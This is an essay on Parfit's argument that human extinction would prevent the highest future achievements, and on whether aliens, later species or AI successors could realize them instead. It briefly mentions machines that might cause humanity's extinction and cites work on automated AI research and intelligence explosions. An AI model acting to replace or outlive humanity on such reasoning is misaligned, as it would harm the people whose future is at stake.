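# Human extinction as the loss of future achievements, and whether AI successors could realize them

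## Parfit's closing argument and its premises

Philosophers who ask how bad human extinction would be usually separate the harm to those who die from the loss of what would have come afterwards. Some describe that later loss as a loss of happy lives, others as a loss of discoveries, works of art and just institutions. The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) presented both descriptions on the last two pages of *Reasons and Persons* and held that, on either one, extinction would be far worse than most people think.

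In the version about discoveries, art and justice, the achievements need someone to achieve them, but it is not obvious that only humans could do so. If other beings, perhaps machines that people had built, went on to do the science and make the art, it is unclear whether the loss would be smaller or just as great. Parfit's few sentences are compatible with both answers, so the details of his wording matter.

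### The youth of ethics and the three outcomes

Parfit's passage on extinction is part of a discussion of progress in ethics in Section 154, the last in the book. He believed ethics could still progress, and rejected the complaint, which opens the section, that everything has already been said. His reason was that few people who didn't believe in a god had ever made ethics their life's work. He thought these may include Buddha and Confucius, and he added a few ancient Greeks and Romans, Hume and a handful of others, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Most atheist moral philosophers after Sidgwick studied the meaning of moral language rather than which acts are right. By Parfit's reckoning, many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, so it was the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

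Nuclear war comes in at this point, without any transition. Parfit asks his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit agreed with most people that a war killing 99% of people would be worse than peace, and that a war killing everyone would be worse still, but he disagreed about which difference is greater. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, since that war accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". In 1984 the last 1% was nearly fifty million people, a small fraction of the total, so he cannot have been comparing the outcomes by number of deaths.

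His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to a little under half a second out of twenty-four hours. After the war that kills 99% of people, the rest of this history may still happen.

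Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone rests on an unstated assumption that the surviving 1% would recover and rebuild something like a civilization. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, credits the biologist J.B.S. Haldane with noticing around 1930 that if civilization collapsed and humanity survived, an advanced civilization was not guaranteed to arise again. Someone who cares mainly about science and art should therefore regard a 99% war with no recovery as nearly as bad as a war with no survivors.

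After discussing nuclear war, Parfit returns to ethics, which explains why he put the two subjects together. He expected the most progress in whichever art or science had advanced least so far, and he had just argued that this was non-religious ethics. The youth of ethics is his best evidence that a long future would contain something worth waiting for. The philosopher Simon Coghlan overstates its role in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* when he takes progress in moral philosophy to be Parfit's main reason for thinking the last 1% so important. Parfit wrote of higher achievements in all the arts and sciences, and half of his case rests on happiness, not on ethics as a discipline.

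### Utilitarians and believers in ideal goods

Parfit wrote that his view was the view of "two very different groups of people", but did not say which he belonged to. At the start of the concluding chapter, he admits that he had failed to find a satisfactory theory of beneficence, one that could determine how good it is for more people to exist without absurd results. He may not have chosen between the groups because a conclusion that two rival theories both support can be accepted without first finding the right theory.

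Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. For them, extinction is bad because it would prevent all the happiness that people would have had over a billion years. Parfit attributed to Sidgwick the claim that the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest of conceivable crimes. Sidgwick's claim in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) was slightly different and concerned celibacy, which he used to test Kant's rule that a right act must be one whose principle everybody could follow. He wrote that if everyone refused to have children, that would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. A single celibate does no wrong, but only because there is no danger that everyone else will follow.

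So Sidgwick's crime involves no killing. His claim also rested on a condition that Parfit dropped, the common belief that human happiness is superior to the happiness of other animals. Sidgwick did not think happiness counts for more merely because it is human. He followed Bentham and Mill in counting the happiness of every being capable of pleasure and pain. Humans have a special place in his argument because of a further belief about what they can feel. The crime would be less serious if another creature that could feel as much took humanity's place.

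Parfit's other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. These people care about what Parfit, borrowing a phrase from Sidgwick, called the ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and moral progress, by which he meant a continued advance towards a wholly just worldwide community. They give these goods what philosophers call final value, which means they value them for their own sake and not only as a means to happiness. Their outlook is close to perfectionism, the view that excellence, such as knowledge, creation or the exercise of high abilities, is good in itself.

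Sidgwick meant something narrower by the phrase, and he did not accept the view. He was thinking of the relation in which a conscious being stands to truth, beauty, freedom and virtue. One of his examples is a man who would rather know the truth than half-rely on accepted fictions, even though the truth is more painful. If this man later discovered that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, because he wanted a real connection with how things are, which no feeling could replace. Sidgwick rejected the view because he thought that, when we reflect coolly, we can justify the importance of knowledge or art only by what it does for the happiness of sentient beings. He also observed that common opinion honours the sciences roughly in proportion to their usefulness.

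Sidgwick also complained that anyone who believes in several ultimate goods has to say how much beauty a given amount of truth is worth, and how much happiness we may give up for either. He reported that he could neither find nor construct a systematic answer. Parfit's comparison raises the same problem. The 99% war kills several billion people, so if the step from 99% to 100% is greater than the step from peace to 99%, the achievements that never happen must outweigh those deaths. A utilitarian can get this result by adding up happiness on both sides, but a believer in ideal goods has no such sum and must say outright that the highest achievements matter more than the lives of almost everyone now alive.

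That is hard to claim seriously, and Parfit gave his readers grounds for doubting it. Earlier in the same book he discussed the Elitist View, which gives more moral weight to the fortunes of the best-off than to those of everyone below them, and he thought most of us would find it impossible to believe. The Elitist View is about the quality of people's lives, which makes it a different case, but a similar discomfort arises here. We can still conclude, more modestly, that extinction may be very bad because it prevents the highest achievements in the ideal goods, whether or not this loss is worse than the loss of several billion lives. We can call the argument for this conclusion the achievements argument.

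### The argument in steps

Written out, the achievements argument has three premises:

1. What matters most is the highest achievements in the sciences, the arts and moral progress.
2. If humanity survives, these achievements will come in future centuries.
3. If humanity is destroyed, no one else will make them.

It follows that the destruction of humanity would prevent what matters most, which would be extremely bad.

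Parfit stated the premises about value and timing in roughly these words. He stated the timing premise without qualification, though he ended the book more cautiously, remarking that high hopes for ethics are "not irrational". Whether the best is still to come is a large, separate question. He never separately stated the third premise, the no-substitute premise, but it is implicit in his claim that the destruction of mankind "would prevent further achievements of these three kinds". Destroying humanity would certainly prevent further human achievements, but it would prevent all further achievements only if nobody else were going to make any.

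The premise about value ranks sciences, arts and moral progress above other things, without specifying which species should produce them. Human beings enter the argument only through two factual claims, that they would reach the highest achievements if they lasted long enough and that nobody else would. Sidgwick's argument about the crime of destroying humanity has the same structure, but its factual claim is that humans are happier than other beings. On this neutral reading, an achievement has the same value whoever makes it, and humanity matters to the argument because it happens to be the only candidate for reaching the highest ones.

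If only the peak counts, the size of the loss from extinction depends heavily on the no-substitute premise. Suppose, for simplicity, that achievements lie on a single scale. Let *p* be the highest point anyone has reached so far, *h* the point humanity would reach if it survived, and *o* the highest point that others reach after humanity has gone, where *o* is no higher than *h*. The loss is then *h* − max(*p*, *o*). This equals *h* − *p*, everything humanity would have added, if the others never get past the present level, and zero if they reach *h*.

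The happiness of beings on a distant planet adds to the total whether or not humanity survives, so it does not reduce the loss of human happiness. Only beings who took the place of future people could make up for that loss. For someone who believes in the highest achievements and accepts the neutral reading, how bad human extinction would be depends much more on whether other beings exist.

Achievements don't really fall on a single scale, and treating them as if they did distorts some of the ideal goods more than others. Two civilizations that investigate the same universe should find many of the same laws, so one's science could fairly naturally substitute for the other's. Substitution makes less sense for art. Great music on another planet would not make Bach superfluous, and the works that human composers never got to write would still be missing. Parfit also said that the highest achievements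 matter *most*, so lesser ones could still matter somewhat.

The premise about value can also be read as saying that what matters most, wholly or partly, is that *humanity's own history* should go on to contain the highest achievements. Several of Parfit's phrases fit this human-history reading. In the title of the section, he suggests that human history may be just beginning. The billion years would be part of "civilized human history". He also describes moral progress as a *continued* advance, which suggests that it starts from the injustices people live with now. A perfectly just society of beings who had never heard of us would be splendid, but it would not continue our advance.

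Other writers make the same move without remarking on it. Coghlan proposed to strengthen Parfit's case by appealing to the whole range of "extraordinary human achievement", from architecture to medicine. The word "human" specifies a species, which the premise about value did not. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* states more explicitly that our lives have value largely because they "form part of ongoing human history". This claim is about lives, but applying it to achievements leads almost directly to the human-history reading.

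This change shortens the argument. If *only* achievements within human history matter, the destruction of humanity prevents them by ending that history, and the loss is just as great whether or not there are scientists on other planets. If belonging to human history is only part of what matters, others could make up for the missing knowledge and beauty, but not for the early end of human history. Either way, a defender of the argument now has to explain why it should matter whose history an achievement belongs to. The no-substitute premise also remains in part, as a question about who belongs to human history, because some non-human beings might have a claim to be carrying it on themselves.

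The human-history reading is different from the wish to preserve humanity. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts philosophers who want more flourishing lives with philosophers who want to conserve existing things of value, including humanity. Such a conservationist could be content if humanity survived for a billion years and discovered nothing, but someone who holds the human-history reading would be disappointed.

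Parfit's 1984 book leaves open which reading he intended, though as a whole it leans towards the neutral one. In the same concluding chapter, he described the book's general drift as a movement towards impersonality, and said that his conclusions in the part on future generations were impersonal "in the clearest and strongest sense". But the impersonality he had in mind concerns whether an outcome must be worse *for* somebody in order to be worse. Someone can reject that requirement and still care who makes the discoveries.

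### Minds elsewhere and later species

Three kinds of being could make the no-substitute premise false: minds on other planets, a later intelligent species on Earth, and artificial beings that people built before dying out. A reader in 1984 would probably not have questioned the premise, but for much of Western history educated people would have rejected it.

Moynihan traces the old attitude to an assumption that the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in 1936. As Moynihan explains in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, the plain form of the principle is that whatever can happen will happen, and a stronger form adds that it will happen again and again. Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish for good, this would already have happened, yet all the species still exist. Lucretius thought that our world would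 one day fall apart, but he denied that any kind of creature could have a last member, and he was sure that many peoples lived on other worlds. Many Christian writers added that the universe must be as full of valuable things as it can be, though Moynihan notes that one could believe in humanity's return without that addition.

The belief persisted through early geology. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley, working between the 1660s and the 1710s, both accepted that catastrophes had wiped out huge numbers of living things. According to Moynihan, they also assumed that people and civilizations had come back each time. Hooke even imagined a "preceding learned Age" before the last disaster, which may have known more than his own. On this view, later scholars would recover or surpass even the highest achievements lost in a disaster. In *The end of the world*, published in The Conversation, Moynihan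 recounts a dinner party in the 1760s at which somebody asked Denis Diderot whether humans would die out. Diderot said yes, but that the two-legged animal called man would return after several million years. A British astronomer had written in 1750 that the loss of our planet would matter as little to the cosmos as births and deaths matter on Earth.

These writers were not especially callous. In Moynihan's summary, they expected humanity or *something of equal worth* to return, and that phrase expresses the neutral reading. They had a false picture of nature but reasoned correctly from it. If a mind of equal worth is as good as a human one, and such minds are bound to come back, then extinction is an interruption.

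The belief that humans would return after a catastrophe faded slowly. In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described the usual cycle of ruin and renewal, and a reviewer was shocked that he had not promised any people in the next cycle. Le Cat replied that there were enough bones in the ground to amuse the new inhabitants, "if there be any". Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it for good. The geologist Charles Lyell once thought that the iguanodon might return to the woods, but by the late 1850s he had privately accepted that extinction was a law for humans as much as for animals. He still expected "more intellectual beings" to follow us, in a future from which "our race shall be excluded". Lyell's note supports both the view that the life of the mind would continue and the view that our extinction would still be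 a loss.

Salon (2023) describes the same once-universal confidence that humanity was indestructible, but dates the first sharp break with it to the mid-nineteenth century, later than Moynihan does. The disagreement is mostly about when scattered doubts amount to a change of mind. Moynihan admits that he relies on quotations from people whose writings survive, which are better evidence that the belief existed than of how many people held it.

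Even with plenitude abandoned, the no-substitute premise is not fully secure, because the evidence about other planets is mainly silence and the premise also has to cover minds that have not evolved yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan pictured technological civilizations arising on many worlds, with some surviving their own inventions and others perishing. If he were right, the neutral reading would make human extinction a much smaller loss to science. It would also have the stranger implication that a civilization far ahead of ours had already made most of our future discoveries redundant, even if humanity lived on happily for a billion years. Some people will regard that as a reason to reject the neutral reading.

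A later species on Earth is a different sort of substitute, since it would probably get its chance only because humanity had gone. Parfit's billion years are a vast future for humanity to lose, but also a very long time in which another intelligent species could evolve. His worst outcome is a war that kills every person, and such a war might leave plenty of other animals alive. Darwin thought surviving animals would be enough for high intelligence to evolve again. In an 1860 letter, which Moynihan quotes in *Don’t Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, he supposed that every vertebrate except the reptiles had perished, and predicted that after "millions of ages" the reptiles would rise to the level of the mammals and be "possibly more intellectual".

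Moynihan replies with another idea of Darwin's. A species is the product of one particular line of descent, and once that line breaks, the same form never reappears. More complex things need more history behind them, which is why hydrogen is found throughout the universe and kangaroos on only one planet. If an asteroid had not wiped out the dinosaurs, we could not assume that anything like a human being would have evolved. This is a good argument against the return of *Homo sapiens*, but it is weaker against the no-substitute premise's other critics, because the neutral reading requires only some species able to do science and care about justice. Evolution would also be starting from the surviving animals rather than from the simplest organisms. Human-like intelligence may well be a fluke, as many biologists have insisted since the 1960s, but one case is very little evidence, and a person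 who puts the chance of a successful second attempt at, say, one in ten should count the expected loss as somewhat smaller than Parfit did.

### Descendants, successors and supra-humans

The remaining substitutes are ones that people might make. A successor here means a non-human being or civilization that humanity in some way produced and that exists after humanity. An advanced artificial intelligence that outlived us would be one. Parfit's example leaves out this possibility, because a nuclear war that killed everyone in 1984 would have left no machines capable of carrying on without us. Other kinds of extinction might leave such machines behind, and in some cases the machines would have caused the extinction.

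Recent writing on risk sometimes states the hidden premise explicitly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the extinction of a biological species from the destruction of humanity's future potential, since human descendants or other successors might continue civilization. It still classes biological extinction as an existential catastrophe, but on the stated assumption that the relevant prospects for humanity's future would disappear as well. That assumption is related to the no-substitute premise, and a successor that did science well would challenge both.

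Parfit's vocabulary changed over the years. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes a 2011 passage in which Parfit wrote that we shall soon have the power to transform "ourselves and our successors". In a June 2015 talk, which MacAskill also quotes, Parfit said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no intelligent beings anywhere else in the observable universe. If so, only we could "provide the origin" of a civilization that might fill the galaxy and last for billions of years. Being the origin of a civilization is a smaller role than being its author, and humanity could fill it without being there to see the results. MacAskill complains that Parfit's written work asserted the special importance of our time without arguing for it, and he thinks the claim, as MacAskill defines it, is probably false.

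In a later talk on future people, Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and have no children. Nobody dies young, and human history ends quietly. He thought this would still be very bad, "given what our successors could achieve in the next billion years". The example is close to Sidgwick's universal celibacy, but Parfit mentions achievement where Sidgwick spoke of happiness. Parfit was also trying to answer the separate objection that such an ending might be worse for no one. In the example, "successors" must include at least ordinary human descendants, since those are the people the long-lived generation chooses not to have.

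Parfit gives the fullest statement on the closing pages of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He hopes that "our descendants or successors" will end the risks to humanity by spreading through the galaxy, and that "future humans, or supra-humans" may achieve great goods that we cannot now imagine. He also returns to Nietzsche's image of an open sea, the epigraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), so he seems to have known that he was revisiting the old argument. In the earlier book, mankind had to survive for the highest achievements to come, whereas in 2017 Parfit allows that the beings who achieve them may be something more than human.

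One sentence on those pages bears on the choice between the two readings. Parfit wrote that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more" whether we shall have descendants or successors. The "even more" would make no sense on a pure human-history reading, because the value of our history would not depend on who else was out there. The neutral reading explains it, because if we are alone, no one else can substitute for us. Yet "even more" also implies that having descendants or successors would matter a good deal even if the universe were full of rational beings. A believer in happiness can explain that, since more good lives are better wherever they happen, and so can someone who gives partial weight to human history.

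Parfit did not mention machines in these passages, and "supra-humans" could just as well be people who have altered their own biology. Nor did he say what would make a being *our* successor, beyond coming after us and owing its start to us. He wrote "descendants or successors" as though the difference were not very important. On the neutral reading, he was entitled to do so, provided that the successors could do what he hoped for. On the human-history reading, most of the remaining dispute is about that difference.

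## Whether the highest achievements still lie ahead

The achievements argument depends on the premise that, if humanity survives, the highest achievements will lie in the future. Parfit's best evidence for this premise was that ethics is a young field.

Parfit could point to his own work. A few pages before the passage on extinction in *Reasons and Persons*, he listed the kinds of argument he had used in the book. One kind relies on a fact whose moral importance almost everyone has overlooked, such as that our choice of policies affects who will be born. A policy with terrible effects in three centuries may therefore be worse for nobody, since the people who suffer those effects would never have existed under a different policy. Parfit suspected that many more arguments of this kind had yet to be found.

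This is decent evidence that ethics in 2100 will be better than ethics in 1984. It gives little reason to expect progress in physics or music, which are old, and Parfit merely asserted that higher achievements were possible in these fields. Even for ethics, youth is ambiguous evidence. A subject may be undeveloped because few people have tried it, which was Parfit's explanation for ethics, or because there is little in it to discover.

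Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studied under Parfit, relies on the length of the future instead. He opens *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, with the thought that human history is just beginning if all goes well. He writes that the Earth will stay habitable long enough for people to reach "heights of flourishing unimaginable today". In a talk from the same year, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he applied this reasoning to the ideal goods. He said that whether we care about the greatest knowledge, the greatest art or the most just societies, almost all of it should be in the future, because the future is potentially much longer than the past. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Ord also appeals to happiness, but humanity's promise for achievement is what really moves him.

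Parfit's premise is about the *highest* achievements, so it needs a reason to expect something higher than before. Showing that "almost all" achievements lie ahead would not be enough, because that is a claim about quantity. If every century produces the same amount of good music, a future ten thousand times longer than the past will contain nearly all the good music there ever is, even if none of it is better than what we already have. The length of the future does supply a statistical reason to expect higher achievements, since the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few.

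### An illustration: setting records

Suppose, for illustration, that each person's achievement is an independent draw from the same fixed distribution, so nobody learns from anyone else and no generation has an advantage. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far. In 1983, Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lifespans of about a hundred years.

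Every person, past or future, is then equally likely to be the one who achieves most. The probability that this person is still to come is

500 trillion / (500 trillion + 117 billion) ≈ 0.9998,

or about 99.98%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference to this figure, as long as ties are rare, but the length of the future does. The review of *The Precipice* takes Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, supposes that the risk stays the same in every later century, and arrives at an expected future of six centuries. Eight billion people at a time, living about eighty years each, would add only 60 billion lives in that period. The chance that the best is still to come would drop to about one in three. So the premise needs humanity to survive for a very long time, and getting through the next war would not be enough.

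How much better the future best would be is a separate matter, and here the shape of the distribution decides nearly everything.

| Distribution of achievement | Typical best of 117 billion past lives | Typical best of 500 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | just under 100 | just under 100 |
| Normal (a bell curve, like height) | 6.7 standard deviations above average | 7.9 standard deviations above average |
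| Pareto with exponent 2 | 340,000 times the minimum | 22 million times the minimum |

If achievement is normally distributed, the record rises by roughly one standard deviation. On a scale like that of IQ tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, it would go from about 201 to about 218. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. With exponent 2, doubling the level of achievement cuts the share of lives that exceed it to a quarter, and the best of *n* draws grows with the square root of *n*. There are about 4,270 future lives for each past one, so the future record would typically be about 65 times the past one, 65 being roughly the square root of 4,270.

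If no successor takes humanity's place, the loss from extinction is *h* − *p*, the gap between the future record and the present one. All three distributions make a new record almost certain, but the gap is negligible in the uniform case and modest in the normal case. In the Pareto case, the present record is only about 1.5% of the future one. Someone who infers an enormous loss from the near-certainty of a new record is therefore implicitly assuming a heavy-tailed distribution.

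Nobody knows which distribution is right, or even whether achievement has a scale on which "65 times better" makes sense. Scientists receive very unequal numbers of citations, which hints at a heavy tail, but citations measure attention. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured citation inequality across 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets an equal share and 1 when a single paper gets everything. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, drew much of the field towards it. The rise presumably reflects this shift in attention, since computer scientists' talents are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

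Real lives are not independent draws, because what earlier people achieve can either limit or help what later people achieve. A discovery can be made only once, so someone born in 2500 may be cleverer than Darwin but cannot discover natural selection. People in the past have already made some of the greatest discoveries. Ord remarks that for many breakthroughs the question is when somebody makes them, not whether. If so, the number of things left to discover may limit science more than the number of gifted people does, and another trillion lives would add less than the calculation implies.

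However, later work builds on earlier work. A competent physics student can now solve problems that defeated Galileo, and this accumulation favours the future more strongly than any number of fresh draws would. Skills can also be lost. Lu and colleagues recall that after rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over several thousand years. In formal models, such losses occur when people have fewer others to learn from.

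People also differ in their chances of achieving something great. Athens in the fifth century BC had only a few hundred thousand inhabitants, and it would be very unlikely to have produced Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides if everyone in history had the same chance of becoming a great playwright. Most of the 117 billion people born so far spent their lives getting food and never had the opportunity to write a tragedy or prove a theorem. In a free and prosperous future, far more people would be able to attempt such work, per capita, than in the past, while in a miserable one very few might.

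Whether the highest achievements still lie ahead depends a good deal on what counts as an achievement. If an achievement is a single act of discovery, Darwin's may never be surpassed. But knowledge accumulates, so if an achievement is the state of understanding a civilization has reached, any generation that learns something and forgets nothing surpasses every earlier one. Parfit's wording allows both readings, and his premise is much easier to defend on the second.

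### Whether science is running out

The American molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress in the sciences and the arts was nearly over. He pointed out that some sciences have a bounded subject, so only details remain after geographers have mapped the Earth and anatomists the body. He thought that genetics had almost reached this stage. Physics has no obvious boundary, but he expected the cost of experiments and the limits of human understanding to stop it.

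John Horgan, a science journalist, extended the case in *The End of Science* (1996). Scientists had already discovered natural selection, the structure of DNA, relativity, quantum mechanics and the big bang. Horgan thought these theories were close enough to the truth to last, so no later generation would make discoveries on the same scale. He expected researchers to fill in details, find applications, or turn to what he called ironic science, untestable speculation such as string theory.

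The usual reply is that people have said this before and been wrong. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought physicists had probably already established most of the grand underlying principles, and X-rays were discovered a year later. But a few premature announcements don't show that discovery will never end, just as explorers found new coasts for centuries until there were none left to find. The record since 1996 is mixed. In 1998 astronomers unexpectedly found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and in 2026 AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. But the detections of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves confirmed theories that were already decades old, much as Horgan would have predicted.

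The brain was a difficult case for both Stent and Horgan, since nobody has found anything there comparable to the double helix. Both suspected that science might never explain how it gives rise to a mind. They may be right, but this is a guess, and a scientist who did explain it would have a good claim to rank with Darwin.

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured something related to Horgan's claim in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields or chip density, by the effective number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Matt Clancy, reviewing the debate for the OECD, explains that the effective number is how many scientists the research budget could hire if it paid for nothing else, rather than a headcount. Research productivity fell almost everywhere. Doubling the density of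 computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort across the whole US economy had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The average clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But by one measure, research on cotton became more productive, and cancer research had also been becoming more productive until the mid-1980s.

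These figures measure the difficulty of sustaining a constant *percentage* rate of growth, so they support Stent and Horgan less than they seem to. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Each doubling of chip density adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings combined, so chips kept setting records throughout the decline.

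One of the models they discuss makes the difference plain. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort, the growth rate of technology is

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *αA*<sup>−*β*</sup>*S*,

where *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly returns diminish. They estimate *β* at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Suppose that research effort never grows again, and that technology starts out improving by 1.5% a year. Solving the equation gives

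*A*(*t*) / *A*(0) = (1 + 0.015*βt*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

With *β* at 3.4, technology takes about 190 years to double and another 2,000 to double again. After a billion years, it reaches about 185 times its present level. This calculation is not a reliable forecast, but it shows that falling research productivity alone makes progress slower and slower without imposing the ceiling that Horgan's argument requires.

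Later studies dispute what has become harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen, while the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for had declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that research had become better at raising productivity, but that new ideas also made rivals' technologies obsolete sooner. Neither result measures the highest achievements, because a firm can patent any number of small improvements. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's observation that scientific publications have multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened.

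Research on AI is a good test of Parfit's claim about young fields. Lu and colleagues treated each new noun that became established in paper abstracts as an idea, a crude measure but one that can be counted. After each major breakthrough since 2012, the number of active ideas rose to a new peak and then fell, and it fell further after the Transformer than after the previous breakthrough. They warn that the data since 2022 are too limited to support a firm conclusion about language models.

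AI research is also unusual because its products can do some of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that progress would accelerate without any further growth in human labour or computing power if each one-unit gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for recent systems is 9%, and rising. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider full automation using *r*, a measure of the returns to research effort that is above 1 when growth in the AI workforce more than makes up for diminishing returns. The central estimates they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields, though the data are limited and a shortage of computing power could still hold research back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects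 research to get harder in AI and in other fields, but suggests that automation may outweigh this in every field. If it does, the amount of research will no longer depend on how many people are alive, and the calculation that assumes constant effort will be far too pessimistic.

### Art and ethics

It is harder to argue that art improves. The English critic William Hazlitt, in "Why the Arts Are Not Progressive" (1814), contrasted the sciences, which add to a common stock of results, with poetry and painting, which depend on genius and feeling that no one can pass on. He thought the greatest poets and painters had appeared soon after their arts began. Shakespeare fits the pattern, since he began writing about fifteen years after London's first permanent playhouses opened. If Hazlitt was right, Parfit's argument from youth fails for the arts, because a young art will peak soon. And if ethics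 resembles drama more than chemistry, its best work might be over within a century or two of 1960.

Stent had another reason for thinking art was finished. Each generation of composers had dropped some of the previous generation's rules, until almost any sound could count as music and listeners could no longer tell what a piece was meant to convey.

Art doesn't have to progress for its best works to lie ahead, however. In the illustration with 500 trillion lives, nobody improves, and the best is still almost certainly ahead. New art forms also keep appearing (film is only about 130 years old), so a long future could contain many peaks even if each form peaks early. The main difficulty is that "better than Bach" may not have a definite meaning. A future composer might write something as great as the Mass in B minor in a very different style, and there might be no fact about which was greater.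 The future would then hold more achievements at the highest level so far, but none above it.

If only the peak counts, a future that never surpasses past art adds nothing, and extinction would be no loss to art. Few people who love music will believe that. It would be dreadful to lose a thousand composers of Bach's rank even if none of them surpassed him. A defender of the achievements argument can agree by counting every work above some very high standard. The premise about timing then becomes easy to satisfy, because a long future only needs to match the present standard occasionally. But Parfit's second group, who saw little value in a mere sum of happiness, would then be adding up masterpieces. They could soften this objection by giving more weight to great works in new styles than to great works in old ones.

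Moral progress can be practical or theoretical, and there is plainly room for the practical kind. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries but thinks that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. He counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among the remaining injustices. No wholly just worldwide community has ever existed, so creating one would certainly be a higher achievement than any before it.

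In theory the prospects are less clear. Parfit admitted that we cannot yet predict whether people will come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher is more doubtful. In *The Lure of the Peak*, his review of *On What Matters*, he objects to relying on people's reactions to imaginary cases. He argues that scientists standardize their observations, but nobody has any standard for judging these cases well. Parfit had argued in 1984 that objectivity need not be all-or-nothing. Some moral questions may have true answers on which people will eventually agree, and others may have none. That would leave room for great discoveries in ethics, but less than he hoped for.

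### Whether the future would be good

Roger Crisp, another Oxford philosopher, raises a worry that applies however high the achievements would be. In a 2021 article in the *New Statesman*, he argued that some agony may be so bad that no amount of good can make up for it. Since a long future would contain a great deal of agony, extinction might be better. Crisp urged philosophers to take this possibility more seriously, without claiming that extinction would be better. David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) and holds that it would be better if there were no more people. According to the review of *The Precipice*, Ord once took comfort in the thought that people who never exist cannot suffer, though he later changed his mind.

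Crisp's worry doesn't undermine the prediction about achievements, because the same centuries could contain both the finest mathematics ever done and unbearable suffering. It does challenge the inference from that prediction to the conclusion that extinction would be very bad *overall*. To defend that inference, a believer in ideal goods has to hold that the achievements would outweigh the suffering, or that most of the suffering can be prevented. The second seems more promising, since preventing suffering would be part of the moral progress that Parfit hoped for.

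Survival might also bring neither great suffering nor great achievement. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, works through an example with invented numbers. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, realizes on average 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise the expected value by 2 percentage points, whereas making sure that survivors realize all of that value would raise it by 72. If these numbers are even roughly right, survivors would probably fail to realize most of the value that extinction would rule out, whereas Parfit wrote that the highest achievements *would* come in future centuries.

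## What an achievement is and whether an AI can have one

Parfit expected the highest achievements to come in future centuries, but he did not say whether he meant the things people make or the making of them. A proof, for example, is a series of steps that anyone can copy and check, while proving the theorem is something a particular person did, perhaps over many years. Normally there is a proof because someone has worked it out, so nobody has to say whether the proof or the proving matters. But a computer can produce a proof that no person has worked out. If all the value lies in the product, the computer has supplied everything that Parfit's second group hoped for from science, but if some of it lies in the achieving, it also matters whether the computer has achieved anything.

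### Difficulty and the will

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford summarizes the theory from her book *Achievement* (2015). She describes an achievement as a process that ends in a product, which need not be valuable. For example, standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but Hillary and Tenzing's climb was a great achievement. An acorn's growth into an oak is also a process that ends in a product, so Bradford adds two conditions to exclude such cases.

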